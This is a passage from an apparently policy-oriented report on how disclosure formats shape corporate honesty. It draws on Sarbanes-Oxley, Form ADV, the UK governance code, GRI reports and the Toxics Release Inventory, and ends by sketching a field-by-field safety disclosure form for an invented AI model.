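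Critics of the bill object that developers would be certifying themselves. Supporters can reply that American carmakers already certify that their ordinary cars meet federal standards, without NHTSA approval before sale, but federal standards for brakes or seat belts come with set tests, which NHTSA can repeat on a car bought from a dealer. No equivalent test exists for whether a car drives safely in traffic, so a company would be certifying that it was satisfied with its own argument for the car's safety. An independent assessor could make that certificate more credible, and UL 4600, a voluntary industry standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles, already calls for one. The bill will lapse, as its predecessor did, unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

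## What has financial reporting shown about signatures, explanations and standard wording?

NHTSA's 2016 letter would have had an official sign beside each of 15 safety claims, but no company ever sent one. Since 2002, American executives have had to sign statements vouching for their companies' accounts, and they can go to prison for knowingly signing a false one. Financial regulators also collect yes/no answers about past misconduct, explanations from companies that depart from a code, and free-text descriptions of risk. Researchers can compare decades of these filings with the frauds, corrections and share prices that followed.

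### Signing under threat of prison

In June 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, issued an order to about 945 of the largest companies. Their chief executives and finance chiefs had to swear that the companies' latest reports were materially truthful and complete, or explain why they would not. A month later, Congress made signed certification a permanent requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

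*Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* explains that section 302 of the Act requires the chief executive and finance chief to personally certify the accuracy of the company's financial filings and vouch for the internal controls that produce the figures. Section 906 requires a further certification and makes knowing or wilful violations a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Section 404 requires managers to report every year on the controls themselves, such as a rule that the person who approves a payment can't also send it. According to FindLaw, a legal information site, the SEC's rules also required the company's independent auditor to attest to that report.

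The signatures under sections 302 and 906 are close to checkbox attestations, but with an unusually heavy penalty. Section 404 adds assurance.

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem tested whether certification mattered to investors and found that it did not, according to Florida State University (2007), where Haslem taught. Haslem's explanation was that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". By Bayes' rule, a signature that nearly every executive gives should also do little to change investors' views.

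A signature that every company gives can still be useful if it changes what companies do before they sign. Of the 100 invented companies at the start of this report, 60 had kept their promise to test their models. Suppose the threat of prison made 20 of the other 40 run the tests, and all 100 then signed. A reader could then be 80% confident that any one company had kept its promise, up from 60%, but the signatures wouldn't show which 20 were lying.

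Some of the evidence from company accounts fits this explanation. After the rules took effect, quarterly reporting improved at the companies that had previously stretched their figures the most. Companies also became less likely to just meet or narrowly beat their earnings forecasts in the second, third and fourth quarters, which can mean that managers had been adjusting the figures to reach those forecasts. But the same Act created a new body to supervise auditors, and the scandals had given everyone a reason to be more careful, so comparing accounts from before and after 2002 can't show that the signature caused all of the improvement.

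Section 404 allows a better comparison, because companies below a size threshold were exempt. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore compared companies just above and just below the threshold that had announced restatements (corrections to published earnings). The exempt companies replaced their chief executives at a significantly higher rate after the Act than before, while those that had to comply became less likely to replace theirs. The law didn't require any company to dismiss its chief executive. *How Sarbanes-Oxley Changed Firms’ Responses to Announcements of Earnings Restatements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes a dismissal as a costly and visible way to signal a commitment to change.

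Perhaps companies with an audited report on their controls already had some way to reassure investors, while exempt companies had to do more. If so, outsiders put some value on the process behind section 404. But the study measured only how companies responded to errors, not whether section 404 prevented them.

### Yes/no answers that predict fraud

Investment advisers, the firms that manage other people's money for a fee, give the SEC much more revealing information by ticking boxes. On its registration form, Form ADV, an adviser must state, for example, whether the firm or anyone closely connected with it has been convicted of a felony in the past ten years, and whether the SEC has ever found that any of them made a false statement. An adviser that answers "yes" must give details, such as the date, the court and the outcome, on a further page. The person who signs the form does so under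 penalty of perjury.

In *Predicting fraud by investment managers*, Dimmock and Gerken (2012) tested whether the answers in several years of these filings could predict investment fraud. Answers about past violations, conflicts of interest and monitoring were all significant predictors. An investor who avoided the 5% of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29% of the fraud cases and over 40% of the money lost.

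If ten of 1,000 advisory firms were committing fraud, flagging the riskiest 5% would pick out 50 firms, about three of them fraudulent. The other seven frauds would be among the 950 unflagged firms. A flagged firm would therefore be nearly eight times as likely to be a fraud as an unflagged one, but about 47 of the 50 flagged firms would be honest. An investor could reasonably avoid all 50, since there would be 950 others to choose from. A regulator could hardly punish the flagged firms on this evidence, but it could inspect them first.

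An adviser running a fraud will not admit to it on Form ADV, but may still truthfully report an old conviction or a conflict of interest, which can help predict the fraud. Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) later found that frauds by rogue employees were easier to predict than firm-wide frauds, although both were significantly predictable. This may be because the people running a firm-wide fraud also control what goes on the form.

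These boxes are much more informative than the tick for M-4, the invented AI model. "Has a court convicted you of a felony in the past ten years?" is a question about a specific event, so neither the adviser nor the reader has to decide what counts as rigorous. A false "no" is a crime, and it can be exposed without the adviser's help because courts and regulators keep their own records of convictions and violations. Answers about conflicts of interest are harder for the public to verify, but SEC inspectors can compare them with a firm's trading records.

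A box on Form ADV is useful even when it concerns a public court case, because finding such cases without the form would mean searching every court and regulator for thousands of firms and their staff. The form puts these scattered records into the same fields for every adviser, and the prediction model depended on that.

The study doesn't show that yes/no boxes work better than free text under the same penalties, because it had no comparison group of advisers who described their past in free text. Investors also don't seem to have made much use of the boxes. If clients had known about the risk and demanded something in return, one would expect riskier firms to have delivered better performance or charged lower fees, but Dimmock and Gerken found no evidence of either.

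### How British companies explain themselves

Companies with a main London listing can depart from the UK Corporate Governance Code, a set of standards for boards, if they explain why. *Corporate Reporting* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, traces this duty to the UK Listing Rules. As Shrives points out in a study, no regulation covers what an explanation must contain. Companies are therefore legally required to explain but can write almost anything.

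Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, examined how 245 large non-financial companies used that freedom between 1998 and 2004. They checked 1,286 annual reports against eight provisions of the Code. One provision required at least a third of the board to be non-executive directors, who don't help run the company day to day. This gave them 10,288 cases of a company either following a provision or departing from it.

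Compliance rose from 76.7% of cases in 1998 to 91.4% in 2004. The explanations for the remaining cases were mostly poor. Arcot and colleagues sorted them into specific explanations, which mentioned verifiable facts about the company's circumstances, and general ones, which didn't. They made no judgement about whether a reason made business sense, so their count of good explanations is generous. For most provisions, they sum up 100 annual reports roughly like this:

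| What the company did | Reports out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Followed the provision | 90 |
| Departed and gave a specific explanation | 2 |
| Departed and gave a general explanation | 6 |
| Departed and gave no explanation | 2 |

These rounded figures fit the later years best, since companies complied in only 84.7% of cases over the whole period. On average, companies gave no explanation for 17% of departures, although the Code required one.

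Two companies' answers about the same provision show the difference between a specific and a general explanation. In 1998 the engineering group BBA had not appointed a senior independent director, a director other than the chair whom people can approach with concerns. It explained that three non-executive directors had joined in the past 12 months and that the board needed time to settle. A reader could check those appointments and would have reason to ask again in a year or two. Reuters had not appointed one in 1999 either, and its explanation was that it considered the appointment "unnecessary at present", which any company could write in any year.

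The subject of the provision made a large difference, as the subject of a question did in the HAIP questionnaire. Companies gave specific explanations for more than 40% of departures from the provision on senior independent directors but only 14% of those concerning nomination committees, although the duty and format were the same for both. Arcot and colleagues suspect that explanations are better where companies have a greater variety of reasons for departing. They also propose comparing the number of specific explanations with the number of departures with no explanation. If the latter are more common, the freedom to explain is probably doing little good, and a fixed rule might work better.

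Companies rarely improved a weak explanation and tended to repeat it every year until they complied. This suggests that any shareholder pressure was for compliance rather than for better explanations. The version that Arcot and colleagues published in 2010 also reports rising compliance and frequent use of standard explanations.

The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions for years and explained this poorly or not at all. Shareholders apparently did not object while the company did well. In July 2004, after taking over its rival Safeway, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, and three more soon followed. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005.

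Investors might have earned more if they had read the explanations earlier. Shares in companies that complied or gave specific explanations returned about 5% a year more than shares in companies that gave general explanations or none. When Arcot and colleagues adjusted for company size and market value relative to book value, the gap exceeded 12%. They didn't adjust for momentum, the tendency of recently rising shares to keep rising, though they thought it could matter. The gap also doesn't show that writing a better explanation improves a company, since well-run companies may find it easier to explain themselves.

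### Too much compliance?

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which is responsible for the UK Corporate Governance Code, reviews a sample of 100 annual reports each year. The number of companies disclosing at least one departure from the Code fell from 73 in 2022 to 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025). It then rose to 39, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (November 2026). The FRC still found the quality of the explanations inconsistent.

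Samples of 100 can easily differ by several companies by chance, so the fall from 28 to 25 is not evidence of a real change, and the rise to 39 is only moderate evidence of one. The review that found 39 was also the first against a new edition of the Code. The drop from 63 to 28 is too large to be chance, but part of it may be due to a provision on executives' pensions. Many companies used to depart from that provision, and in 2025 only three did. Fewer departures can mean that companies changed what they do, that they became more reluctant to admit a departure, or both.

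The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) reports that several companies claimed full compliance but had clearly departed from one or more provisions. The FRC had made the same complaint in its 2021 guidance. One advantage of a precise provision is that readers can check such claims. If the Code limits a chair to nine years and the annual report gives the year of appointment, a reader can refute a false claim of full compliance with one subtraction. No similar check is possible for a claim to be "committed to the highest standards of corporate governance", a phrase in one of the compliance statements that the FRC criticises.

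The FRC's examples also show that a good explanation can be uncomfortable for the company. The Code recommends that an outside party help review the board's performance at least every three years. In the weaker example, a company wrote that its internal questionnaire was designed to keep answers anonymous, and that this was enough to encourage honesty. In the stronger one, a company explained that its external review had been due in 2021 but had been postponed each year because so many directors were changing. It had done internal reviews in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and would decide on the next one during 2025. Readers can see that the external review was several years late. A critic might well find the reason unconvincing, and has enough detail to dispute it.

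FRC (2026) says that investors and their advisers are suspicious of any departure from the Code, so companies declare full compliance even where another arrangement would suit them better, "producing boilerplate reporting that reveals little about how a company is actually governed". Reddy, in *Thinking Outside the Box*, counts this as box-ticking, along with following the letter of a provision while ignoring its spirit. The FRC has an interest in defending the flexibility of its own Code, but its account agrees with what Arcot and colleagues found twenty years earlier.

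### Measuring boilerplate

Arcot and colleagues had to read and judge every explanation. Researchers who study tens of thousands of reports have to automate a similar judgment, commonly by measuring how much a text resembles the previous year's version or a competitor's.

The simplest form of the measure, called cosine similarity, starts by counting how often each word appears in each text. If word *i* appears *aᵢ* times in the first text and *bᵢ* times in the second, the similarity is

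Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²).

The top of the fraction is large when the texts use the same words. The bottom adjusts for length, so a long report doesn't look similar to everything just because it has many words. The result is 1 for texts with the same words in the same proportions and 0 for texts with no words in common.

Suppose a company wrote last year, "Cyber attacks could harm our business." The table shows two invented sentences it might write this year. The last column gives the proportion of words that are names, dates or numbers, a rough measure of how specific a sentence is.

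| This year's sentence | Words shared with last year | Similarity | Names, dates and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyber attacks could harm our customers." | 5 of 6 | 5 / (√6 × √6) = 0.83 | 0 of 6 |
| "Cyber attacks in March closed our Leeds factory." | 3 of 8 | 3 / (√6 × √8) = 0.43 | 2 of 8 |

The second sentence is newer and more specific, and anyone living near the factory could check it. The table compares these sentences with one from last year's report. The same calculation using a competitor's sentence would measure how standard the company's wording is across its industry.

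The two kinds of measure can give conflicting results. A company that repeated the sentence about Leeds every year would score 1 for similarity to its own past while remaining quite specific. Another company could hire a new writer, change every word and still reveal nothing. A similarity score can also stay high when the most important part of a document changes. Adding "not" to the eight-word sentence "The model did reach our limit for hacking" reverses its meaning but leaves a similarity of 0.94. Anthropic's changes to one paragraph of its S-1 would hardly affect a score for the whole filing.

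Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, partly avoided these problems by asking whether the text changed when the business did. They studied the MD&A, the section of American annual reports in which managers discuss the company's results. Repeating last year's wording may be perfectly informative if the business hasn't changed, but it probably isn't after a major economic change at the company.

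Companies rewrote more of the section after larger changes in their operations, as the SEC intended. But the rewrites became smaller over time, and the stock market reacted less to them. Brown and Tucker suggest that the section may have become less useful. Investors may also have become less attentive, since they had far more documents to read. We can't tell from share prices alone whether the reports became less informative or investors read them less.

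In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) used software to measure specificity as the share of words in a report's risk section that were names of people, places and organisations, dates, times, percentages or sums of money. The market reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk sections, and analysts were better able to assess those companies' underlying risk. These are only associations, because companies weren't assigned at random to write specifically, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that all risk sections are equally uninformative.

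Companies could easily manipulate the count if they knew they were being graded on it. A sentence that lists six offices and the year each one opened would score well without describing any risk. A company could also write at length about a specific but minor risk and leave out a serious one. The measure is most useful for finding passages worth reading.

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that American annual reports became longer, more repetitive and fuller of boilerplate between 1996 and 2013, and also less specific and harder to read. They used a program that sorts text into topics according to which words tend to appear together. Three of the 150 topics accounted for virtually all the growth in length: fair value (estimates of what assets would sell for), internal controls and risk factors. New accounting and SEC requirements explained most of that growth.

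A legal duty to discuss a subject in free text can produce a lot of text without making it more specific, but even a mostly standard risk section can be informative when it changes. Filzen (2011) studied companies that updated their risk sections after the SEC began requiring the disclosure, and concluded that the requirement had produced timely disclosure of bad news. Filzen also found some evidence that companies with updates were more likely to have unusually good news later, so an update may partly indicate that both good and bad surprises had become more likely.

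### What companies write about AI

In its latest review of British annual reports, the FRC found that 95 of 100 companies mentioned AI, up from 86 the year before, and that 68 considered it within their risk frameworks.

These figures mainly measure how much attention companies give to AI. The sentence "AI may expose us to legal, security and reputational risks" would count as a mention, although it would be true of a bank, a brewery or an AI laboratory. The figure of 68 is more useful because it separates companies that treat AI as a risk to manage from the 27 or so that only mention it, but a company can put AI in its risk framework without stating which systems it uses or what has gone wrong with them.

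A hypothetical retailer could instead write: "In May our customer-service chatbot promised refunds to 312 people who were not entitled to them. We paid £41,000 and now require staff to approve refunds over £50." This statement includes a date, a system, a loss and a new control. Customers, staff and auditors could contradict it if it were false. It also differs from last year's text and from competitors' reports, so both similarity measures would reflect the difference.

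The FRC made a related criticism of this year's reports in general, which too often described what boards had reviewed, discussed or decided but not what changed as a result. Readers can't learn what anyone found from a count of board discussions about AI, or from a count of red teamers.

A new provision of the UK Code may make some of these statements more definite. Under Provision 29, boards should declare whether their most important internal controls were effective, for financial years starting in 2026. The provision resembles section 404, but it is comply-or-explain and doesn't require an auditor's report. Of the 100 companies, 92 reported that they were preparing for it. A board that relies on AI in its accounts or operations will have to decide whether its AI controls are important enough to include. The first declarations will appear in 2027, and readers will be able to compare them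 with the same companies' earlier statements.

### Do lawsuits cause the boilerplate?

Many lawyers would say that companies write standard warnings because they fear lawsuits, and that the format has little to do with it. American law gives some protection to forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, so a company has a reason to list every danger its lawyers can think of. A detailed statement also gives a disappointed shareholder more to attack than a general warning that competition is intense.

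Companies surely write boilerplate partly because they fear lawsuits, but they also write it where that fear is weak. Britain leaves it to shareholders to judge the explanations companies give under its governance Code, and Arcot and colleagues found that shareholders were largely indifferent to them. Companies still wrote boilerplate, which the FRC blames on suspicious investors rather than lawyers. The AI companies that answered the HAIP questionnaire had no legal duty to do so, and their answers were often just as general.

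Exposure to lawsuits does not always make companies vague, either. The same executives sign for the balance sheet and the risk section of an annual report. The balance sheet must give a figure for the company's cash, and shareholders can sue if it is wrong. In the risk section, the company may write that "our liquidity could be adversely affected". The difference is partly because nobody can state next year's losses as exactly as this year's cash. But risk sections also cover things that have already happened, such as a cyber attack or a failed product, and companies could give dates and amounts for these if required to.

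On Form ADV, investment advisers answer closed questions about past events under threat of punishment. They can tell the truth or lie, but they can't hedge. With an open question, the same threat would encourage vague answers. Lawsuits and question format therefore work together, and estimating how much each contributes would require changing one while holding the other fixed.

Dyer and colleagues considered several explanations for the growth of annual reports, including lawsuits, regulation, globalisation and more complex businesses. They found that new requirements account for most of the growth, but lawyers may still have played a part. Risk factors were one of the three topics that grew, and a requirement to discuss risk may prompt lawyers to add defensive wording.

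In 2020 the SEC changed the format of the risk section but not companies' liability for it. A company whose risk section exceeds 15 pages must now add a summary of no more than two pages. Companies must also group their risks under headings and put those that would apply to any company at the end, under "General Risk Factors". Readers can skip some of the boilerplate more easily, but the new rules don't require a date, a figure or a named system for the remaining risks.

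## Did detailed environmental reporting make companies' claims checkable?

Companies have reported on their environmental record in formats ranging from signed pledges to tables of figures. Their pollution is also recorded in sources they don't control, such as air monitor readings, lawsuits and newspaper stories, so researchers can compare what companies disclosed with what other people observed. That comparison is much harder for the risk section of an annual report.

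### A pledge signed by the chief executive

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

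King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the programme specified what companies had to do but not what results they had to achieve. Its pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each year, members assessed their own progress and sent the association the result, signed by the chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to verify it. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

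King and Lenox could test the programme because a separate law required American factories to report their toxic chemical releases to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). The law applied to members and non-members alike. The study covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

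Some chemicals are far more toxic than others, so King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity, using the smallest spill of each chemical that companies must report as an emergency. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. For each facility, they then estimated what a typical facility of the same size and in the same branch of the industry would emit, and scored the actual facility on how far its emissions were above or below that level.

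Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, so membership was weak evidence that a company polluted more than expected. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, but this result is less certain. It stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, a stricter test that relied on the relatively few companies that joined or left during the period. They are more confident that membership did not speed up improvement. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier.

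The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the period, so the association could truthfully have said that pollution fell after it launched the programme. But members improved no faster than before. Improvement sped up mainly among non-members, possibly because the programme directed outside pressure at them.

These results don't show that a better form would have worked, because the programme had vague standards, no outside verification and no real penalties. King and Lenox mainly blame the lack of sanctions. They contrast the programme with the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which twice passed its assessment of a member to the government regulator. In one of those cases, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

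In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the chemical industry responded to the research by saying it had since replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports King's similar view that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

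### Covering every item on a list

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) publishes widely used guidelines for reports on companies' social and environmental effects. It formerly let companies grade their reports A, B or C by how many of its indicators they covered, and add a plus sign for outside assurance. An A report had to address every core indicator and every indicator for the company's industry, or explain why it left one out. The grade did not measure how well the company had behaved.

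*Sustainability reports as simulacra* (Boiral, 2013) tested whether reports with top grades gave readers complete information. The study compared 23 reports from energy and mining companies for 2007, all graded A or A+, with news of spills, lawsuits, conflicts with local residents and similar events. An event counted only if it fell under a GRI indicator and at least two independent sources had described it. Five researchers found 116 events that met both criteria.

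The companies clearly reported only 10% of these events, or about 12. They didn't mention 54% and described the rest so vaguely or incompletely that a reader would struggle to recognise the problem. Of the 23 reports, 19 had the plus sign for outside assurance. An assurer who checks the figures in a report can easily miss an event that the company left out, and Boiral concludes that the assurance was less reliable than companies claimed.

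A company can cover a topic in its report without disclosing the problem. The European Commission was investigating whether RWE, a German energy company, had illegally kept competitors out of part of the German gas market. GRI has an indicator on anti-competitive behaviour, and RWE's report described its commitment to fair competition. The report also mentioned that the Commission wanted independent companies to run distribution networks, but it left out what the Commission suspected RWE of doing. Someone checking the report against GRI's indicators would find a passage on competition and could tick that indicator off.

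A company can also give an indicator very little space. Rio Tinto's A+ report was 12 pages long. The guidelines had 79 general indicators and 13 for mining, so the report would have had to cover nearly eight per page.

Companies were sometimes more forthcoming when they had to discuss a number. Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, disclosed that it had 86 spills in 2007, more than the year before, although its report illustrated the subject with a photograph of a clean-up exercise. The mining company Teck Cominco acknowledged that its Red Dog mine in Alaska had the largest release in the TRI, but said that 99.9% of this was rock that it stored safely on the site. A critic could investigate that specific claim, which is also a useful warning about what counts as a release in the TRI. But the report did not explicitly mention that residents of nearby towns had announced plans to sue over more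 than 770 alleged violations of environmental rules.

Boiral's method makes the companies look somewhat worse than they may have been. The researchers looked only for negative events, and some were unproven accusations. A multinational might reasonably leave a weak lawsuit out of a report on its worldwide operations. The study also covers only two industries in one year and has no comparison group of companies that reported without the GRI list, which might have left out even more.

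Boiral recommends requiring companies to report the year's main harmful events and answer their critics. That would be closer to the form on which American investment advisers must declare past convictions. If RWE had been asked whether any authority had opened a competition case against it that year, it could not have answered with a paragraph about its commitment to fair competition.

GRI reports also usually included an index where companies declared which indicators they had covered. Baker, in *That companies are making false sustainability claims isn’t the scandal*, describes research at Vienna University that compared these declarations with the reports. For the most popular workforce indicators, 86% of companies declared they had disclosed the information, but only 11% met the indicators' requirements in full.

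These declarations are checkbox attestations, and most were evidently wrong. The researchers could show this without access to the companies' records because GRI had published what each indicator required. A tick against a detailed public definition is much easier to refute than a tick against a phrase like "tests models for dangerous abilities". Even so, Baker complains in the title that nobody had noticed the errors.

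### Questionnaires and selective climate reporting

Some voluntary schemes set the questions as well as the topics. CDP, a non-profit formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project, sends companies a standard questionnaire on subjects such as climate and water on behalf of investors and large customers. It scores the answers from A to D− and gives an F to companies that don't provide enough information, so companies have a reason to answer even unwelcome questions. But CDP also gives credit for plans and management practices, so a company with an A doesn't necessarily pollute less than one with a C.

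The UN Global Compact is still a voluntary scheme, whose members promise to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. They used to write a yearly progress report in whatever form they liked, but since 2023 they have had to complete an online questionnaire.

Comparing the same member's reports from before and after the change would help isolate the effect of format, as it would with the two versions of the HAIP questionnaire. A member that once wrote that it was "committed to eliminating forced labour" might answer a set question by stating how many suppliers it inspected and how many failed, or it might only tick a box to confirm that it has a policy.

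Companies have more freedom to choose what they disclose when a scheme specifies only the topics. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, set up by an international body of financial regulators, recommended that companies report on governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Companies could publicly declare their support. In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to find text on these topics in supporters' reports. They found that companies disclosed selectively, favouring information that mattered less to investors, and concluded that declarations of support were mostly cheap talk.

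This method, like the similarity scores that researchers use on annual reports, can find patterns in what companies write about but can't establish whether what they write is true. It can still show that a company writes at length about its climate committee and hardly mentions its emissions.

Bingler and colleagues want regulators to make the disclosures compulsory. A legal duty would make it harder for companies to skip a heading, but they could still fill it with boilerplate, as some do in the legally required risk sections of American annual reports. Requiring companies to state their yearly emissions in tonnes might prevent this, but it would change the format of the disclosures as well as make them compulsory.

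### Two forms under one law

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) offers a rare chance to compare reporting formats under the same legal duty. Congress created it in 1986, after the Bhopal disaster and a series of leaks from a similar Union Carbide plant in West Virginia. Companies report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the results online, where anyone can search them by area, chemical or type of facility.

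A facility normally completes a detailed Form R for each chemical it uses above a certain amount. If it releases little of the chemical, it can file a two-page Form A instead. The comparison below comes from *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

| | Form R | Form A |
|---|---|---|
| Signature of the owner or a senior manager | Yes | Yes |
| Amounts released | Separate figures for air, water, land and underground | No figures; the amount is below a set limit |
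| Source of the figures | For example, measurements or calculations | Not given |
| Amounts recycled or treated | Yes | No |
| Changes over time | Last year's figures, forecasts for the next two years, and a measure of changes in production | No |
| Contact for the public | Yes | No |

Form A is close to a checkbox attestation. Form R is structured disclosure but not structured evidence, because the facility states what kind of measurement or calculation it used without attaching the record. Both forms come under the same law, go to the same agency and require the same signature, so those factors can't explain why Form R gives readers more to check.

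In December 2006, the EPA raised the limit for using Form A. A facility could now file it for most chemicals if it released no more than 2,000 pounds of the chemical and its total waste of that chemical, including any it recycled or treated, was no more than 5,000 pounds. The old limit was 500 pounds. The database records each Form A as the midpoint of the permitted range of releases, so the recorded figure rose from 250 to 1,000 pounds.

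Suppose a plant releases 400 pounds of a solvent one year and 1,900 the next. If it filed Form R, its neighbours would see that releases had almost quintupled. Under the 2006 rule, it could file Form A in both years, and the database would show 1,000 pounds each time. Both filings would be truthful, but nobody outside the plant could see the increase.

The EPA argued that the change would affect less than 1% of the pounds that facilities reported nationally. GAO estimated that it would let facilities replace 22,193 of nearly 79,000 Form Rs, or 28%, and that 3,565 facilities could stop reporting quantities altogether. Both estimates can be right because many facilities each release small amounts. The national total is more useful for tracking the whole chemical industry, but a family living beside one of the 3,565 facilities needs that facility's figure.

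Congress ended the experiment in 2009. According to EPA, a new rule then restored the 500-pound limit and barred facilities from using Form A for chemicals that persist and build up in the body, such as lead and mercury.

Comparing the two forms shows what information readers lose when a company reports a category instead of a figure, but not whether Form R makes facilities more honest or less polluting, because only facilities with small releases may use Form A.

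Some of Form R's less obvious fields also help readers interpret the figures. *Validity and Self-Reported Data* (Long, Stretesky and colleagues, 2023) cites research suggesting that reported emissions fall when companies' share prices do. Such a company may be making fewer products, cleaning up, or under-reporting. Form R's measure of production helps readers confirm or rule out the first explanation. If releases fall from 10,000 pounds to 6,000 while production falls by 40%, the plant is releasing just as much for each unit it makes.

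### Catching a wrong number

The TRI depends on companies to report their own pollution accurately, and the government rarely punishes them for inaccurate reports. According to Long and colleagues, fewer than 2% of the EPA's compliance cases in one year concerned the TRI. Those cases often involved facilities that had filed nothing, and investigators did not check the accuracy of the figures other facilities reported.

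Outsiders can still test the figures. Companies reported a 48% drop in emissions during the 1990s. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' figures for 12 air pollutants with readings from more than 5,000 EPA monitors, using facilities within 50 kilometres of the monitors. When companies reported large falls, the monitors did not always show similar falls.

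A mismatch can have innocent causes, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report. If reporting facilities produced half of a pollutant near a monitor and cut their emissions by 48%, the reading would fall by only 24%, even if every facility had reported accurately. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore also tested the figures using a method that doesn't depend on the size of the fall.

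They used Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many sets of naturally varying numbers. A release of 100 pounds has to double before its first digit becomes 2, whereas a release of 900 pounds has to grow by only a ninth before its first digit goes back to 1. Figures that range from a few pounds to many thousands therefore tend to start with low digits. The expected share starting with digit *d* is

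log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*).

Under Benford's law, the expected share of numbers that start with 1 is log₁₀(2), or 30.1%, and the share that start with 9 is 4.6%. The table applies the law to 200 invented reports from plants that release the same chemical.

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reports | 60.2 | 35.2 | 25.0 | 19.4 | 15.8 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
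| Actual reports | 46 | 30 | 22 | 18 | 40 | 14 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

Far more of the figures start with 5 than Benford's law predicts. To measure the mismatch across all digits, an analyst can square the difference between each digit's observed and expected counts, divide it by the expected count and add up the results. The digit 5 contributes (40 − 15.8)² / 15.8, or about 37, and the total is about 42. If the figures followed Benford's law, chance would produce a total above 15.5 only about 5% of the time.

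This wouldn't prove that anyone had lied. Staff at many plants may have guessed "about 500 pounds" because they had no measurements. The 500-pound limit for Form A could also distort the pattern by removing many smaller figures. The test doesn't identify which of the 40 reports are wrong, but it gives an inspector a good reason to ask those plants for their records. The test is useless for Form A. Facilities filed nearly 11,000 of these forms in 2005, and if an analyst used the 250-pound midpoint for each one, that would add thousands of figures starting with 2.

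De Marchi and Hamilton reasonably expected companies' figures for a chemical to follow Benford's pattern, with low first digits more common than high ones, if the monitors' readings did. The companies' figures for lead and nitric acid did not, so De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting these emissions accurately. According to Long and colleagues, these were considered the most dangerous of the 12 chemicals. Companies may therefore have had more reason to understate them, but the digits don't show whether companies did so deliberately or made poor estimates.

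Later research suggests that the problem with lead shrank. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) built on the earlier work in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, again using Benford's law. They could repeat the test because plants were still reporting comparable figures, another advantage of keeping the same fields from year to year.

Companies' figures can also make them look worse than they are. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, sent a reporter to investigate apparently dangerous, cancer-causing emissions in Portland. The companies' own data suggested flagrant misconduct, but the reporter found that this alarming picture was false. The figures were public on the EPA's website, yet they had led to no public outcry or enforcement before the reporter began asking about them.

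## How should a safety disclosure form be written, and what would it cost?

Form R was useful to a chemical plant's neighbours because it asked for specific figures about that plant. A form for AI safety promises can ask for the same kind of detail, but companies will have good reasons to withhold some of it and little obligation to provide the rest.

### One item, field by field

The example here is the promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, applied to the invented model M-4. The shortest version of this form item is a yes/no question. The table adds one field at a time, with invented entries.

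| Field | Entry for M-4 | Evasion it closes | Evasion it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested before release? | Yes | Saying nothing about testing | A dozen easy questions would justify the yes |
| Model version | Build of 2 February | Testing an older, weaker model | Giving customers a different build |
| Date | 9–13 February | Testing after release | Backdating |
| Test name | VirusLab 2, 200 of its 300 questions | Calling any exercise "rigorous testing" | Choosing an easy test |
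| Threshold | 68%, fixed on 10 January | Deciding afterwards what counts as dangerous | Setting the level too high |
| Result | 61%, average of five runs | "Met our internal standards" | Leaving out other runs |
| Deviation from policy | Dropped 100 questions that had appeared online | Departing quietly from the safety framework | Departures the company misses or hides |
| Fixed document | Test report 1.0, with a code that identifies the file | Rewriting the evidence later | A report that was false from the start |
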